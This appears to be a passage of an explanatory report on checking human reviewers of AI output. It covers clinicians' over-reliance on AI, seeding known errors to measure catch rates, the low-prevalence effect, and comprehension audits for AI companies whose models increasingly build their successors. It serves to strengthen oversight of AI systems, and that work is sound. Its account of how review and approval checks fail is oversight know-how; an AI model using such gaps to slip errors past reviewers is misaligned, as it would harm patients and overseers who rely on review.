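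Clinicians who had used decision-support tools before missed a share of treatments 2 percentage points higher with the message than without AI, compared with 13 points higher for the other clinicians. This suggests that training might help, but the experienced users also differed from the others in age and profession. All the clinicians reviewed the cases without AI first, so tiredness could explain part of the overall effect.

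The researchers used the right answers to decide which predictions to withhold. A real system would have to rely on its confidence scores and would let some wrong predictions through. An organisation should therefore measure how accurately its own reviewers decide routed cases when they see the accompanying message, rather than assume they are as accurate as when they work without AI.

### Planting known errors

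An organisation can test directly whether reviewers catch mistakes by planting errors among the real cases, counting how many the reviewers catch, and withdrawing any they miss before they do harm. Anthropic's test with the swapped command worked this way.

Airports have done this for years. Their software adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to some images of passengers' bags, and immediately notifies the screener that the threat was not real. Many countries require such systems (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). At many airports, European rules require screeners who miss too many planted threats to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

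Suppose a hospital plants 40 errors among AI-written summaries and its reviewers catch 30. The catch rate is 75%, but 40 errors are a small sample. If p is the observed rate, n the number of planted errors and z = 1.96, a common formula for the 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

This gives a range from about 60% to 86%. The hospital can rule out a catch rate near 100%, but it can't tell whether its reviewers miss one error in seven or two in five. If it introduced a checklist and reviewers then caught 34 of 40, the improvement could easily be due to chance. It would need roughly 290 planted errors to estimate the rate to within about five percentage points. The formula also assumes that the errors are independent, so 40 errors that all test the same reviewer or the same kind of mistake provide less information about the hospital as a whole.

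The hospital also has to count false alarms. *Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) describes a useful design for testing AI systems that evaluate scientific work. Each flawed case is a copy of a verified one with a single fact changed, and the system evaluates both. In a small trial, a chatbot flagged the scale of an experiment as wrong but kept a conclusion that held only at the old scale. Tests of human reviewers could also record separately whether they noticed the error and whether they corrected it properly.

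An organisation can also use seeded errors to test whether reviewers use a confidence score during their normal work. Because the software can withdraw a wrong summary afterwards, the hospital could show the same one to all its reviewers, with a high score for a randomly chosen half and a low score for the rest. The hospital could run the same test with a summary it knows is correct.

### Why people miss rare errors

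People are worse at finding things that seldom appear. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the share of threats people missed rose fourfold when the proportion of bags containing a threat fell from 50% to 1%. Breast cancer is even rarer, at three or four cases for every 1,000 women screened in North America, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

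One reason is that people stop searching sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects, decide faster that nothing is there and become more reluctant to say they have found something. This is partly sensible, since nearly every bag is harmless, but it means they miss more of the real threats.

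Many attempts to remove the effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists some of them, including making people wait before answering and using an eye tracker to point out the parts of the image they hadn't looked at. So a forced delay, which reduced over-reliance in one experiment with doctors, may help less when a reviewer is searching for a rare mistake.

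Planted targets help people find real ones. In one experiment by Becker and colleagues, 81 students looked for a T or an O among similar letters. Adding displays with known targets raised the share of real targets they found from 68.7% to 74.4%. The improvement was clear for the letter that made up 80% of the planted targets (70.5% to 78.9%), but small and possibly due to chance for the other (66.9% to 69.9%). In a similar experiment with eye tracking, people's eyes went to shapes that resembled the letter they had seen most often.

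If reviewers of AI output behave the same way, planting wrong doses would make them better at finding wrong doses but might do little to help them find invented references. However, these studies didn't test reading a document, which is a different task from scanning a screen of letters.

The benefit may also be modest in practice. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that an earlier method, which inserted bursts of frequent targets with feedback, increased false alarms as well as detection. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting known cancers in a simulated screening task did not improve cancer detection compared with having two people read each scan.

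Planting errors can also change the performance it is meant to measure, because errors become more common and reviewers may search harder. If 30 of 1,000 outputs contain mistakes and the organisation adds 40 more, each with a planted error, the share with a mistake rises from 3% to nearly 7%. Any extra effort is useful while the planting continues, but an organisation that tests its staff for one month can't assume they will do as well in the other eleven.

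### Realism and cost

A seeded error has to look like a real one. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners rate 600 of the images onto which their own airport's system had projected a threat. The screeners considered 34% unrealistic, for example because the threat was in an impossible position or because no terrorist would leave it there. The figure was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray, such as shoes or a wallet, and 8% for threats projected onto bags.

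Screeners at that airport caught 88% of planted threats. This probably overstates how many real ones they would catch, since a planted gun lying in plain view on a purse is easy to find. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners. The two figures come from different tests and can't be compared directly, but they are a reason for caution about high scores on planted threats. The scores are more useful for comparing screeners, because those who catch more planted threats also do better on a separate certification test.

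An organisation can make its seeded errors realistic by basing them on errors the AI really made. But it knows only about the errors somebody noticed, and these may be easier to spot than the ones that got through. To check whether its seeded errors are recognisable, it can ask a few reviewers to pick them out of a mix of seeded and real errors. If the reviewers do better than chance, the catch rate may partly measure skill at recognising seeded errors.

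Each planted case also takes a reviewer's time. At five minutes each, 40 cases take a little over three hours and 290 take about 24 hours. The organisation needs a reliable way to withdraw the planted cases, since a false dose left in a patient's record could kill someone. Anthropic avoided this problem by changing only the text on the screen.

### Testing whether approvers understood

Seeded errors suit work with many similar cases. They are harder to use on a large piece of software or a research project, where one approval may cover weeks of work by AI agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes questioning the people responsible instead.

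Bodkin and colleagues are concerned about AI companies that use AI to build its successors. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google say that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 its Claude models led 26% of its research and development work. In that work, the model did most of a task from a general request, while a person supervised and approved the result. A person can do this without understanding the result in detail. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code any more.

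In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains a model. The team responsible then explains it without help from AI, much as a student defends a thesis. At least one person has to understand each important part. The auditors expect thorough knowledge of the design and of what the code does, and a good grasp of the findings. They don't expect anyone to explain aspects of a model's inner workings that no one in the field understands.

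If the team fails, it has to stop that work, and any release that depends on it, until it has fixed the problem. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its permission to release anything. The team can appeal a finding. Auditing takes fairly little work because auditors examine only a sample, but everyone still has a reason to prepare.

Nobody has yet tested whether these audits improve decisions. Bodkin and colleagues expect them to make staff more careful, but the experiment with airline pilots showed that extra accountability doesn't always do this. A team could also study its work just before the audit, in which case passing wouldn't show that anyone understood the work when they approved it. And someone can correctly explain what a program does without noticing that it does the wrong thing.

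A smaller version could suit everyday approvals. Before running an agent's command that a developer has approved, the software could occasionally hide the command and ask the developer which files it would change. A wrong answer would be good evidence that the developer hadn't read the command or hadn't understood it. But a right answer would be weaker evidence of a good review, since the developer might know which files the command deletes without realising that a colleague needs them.
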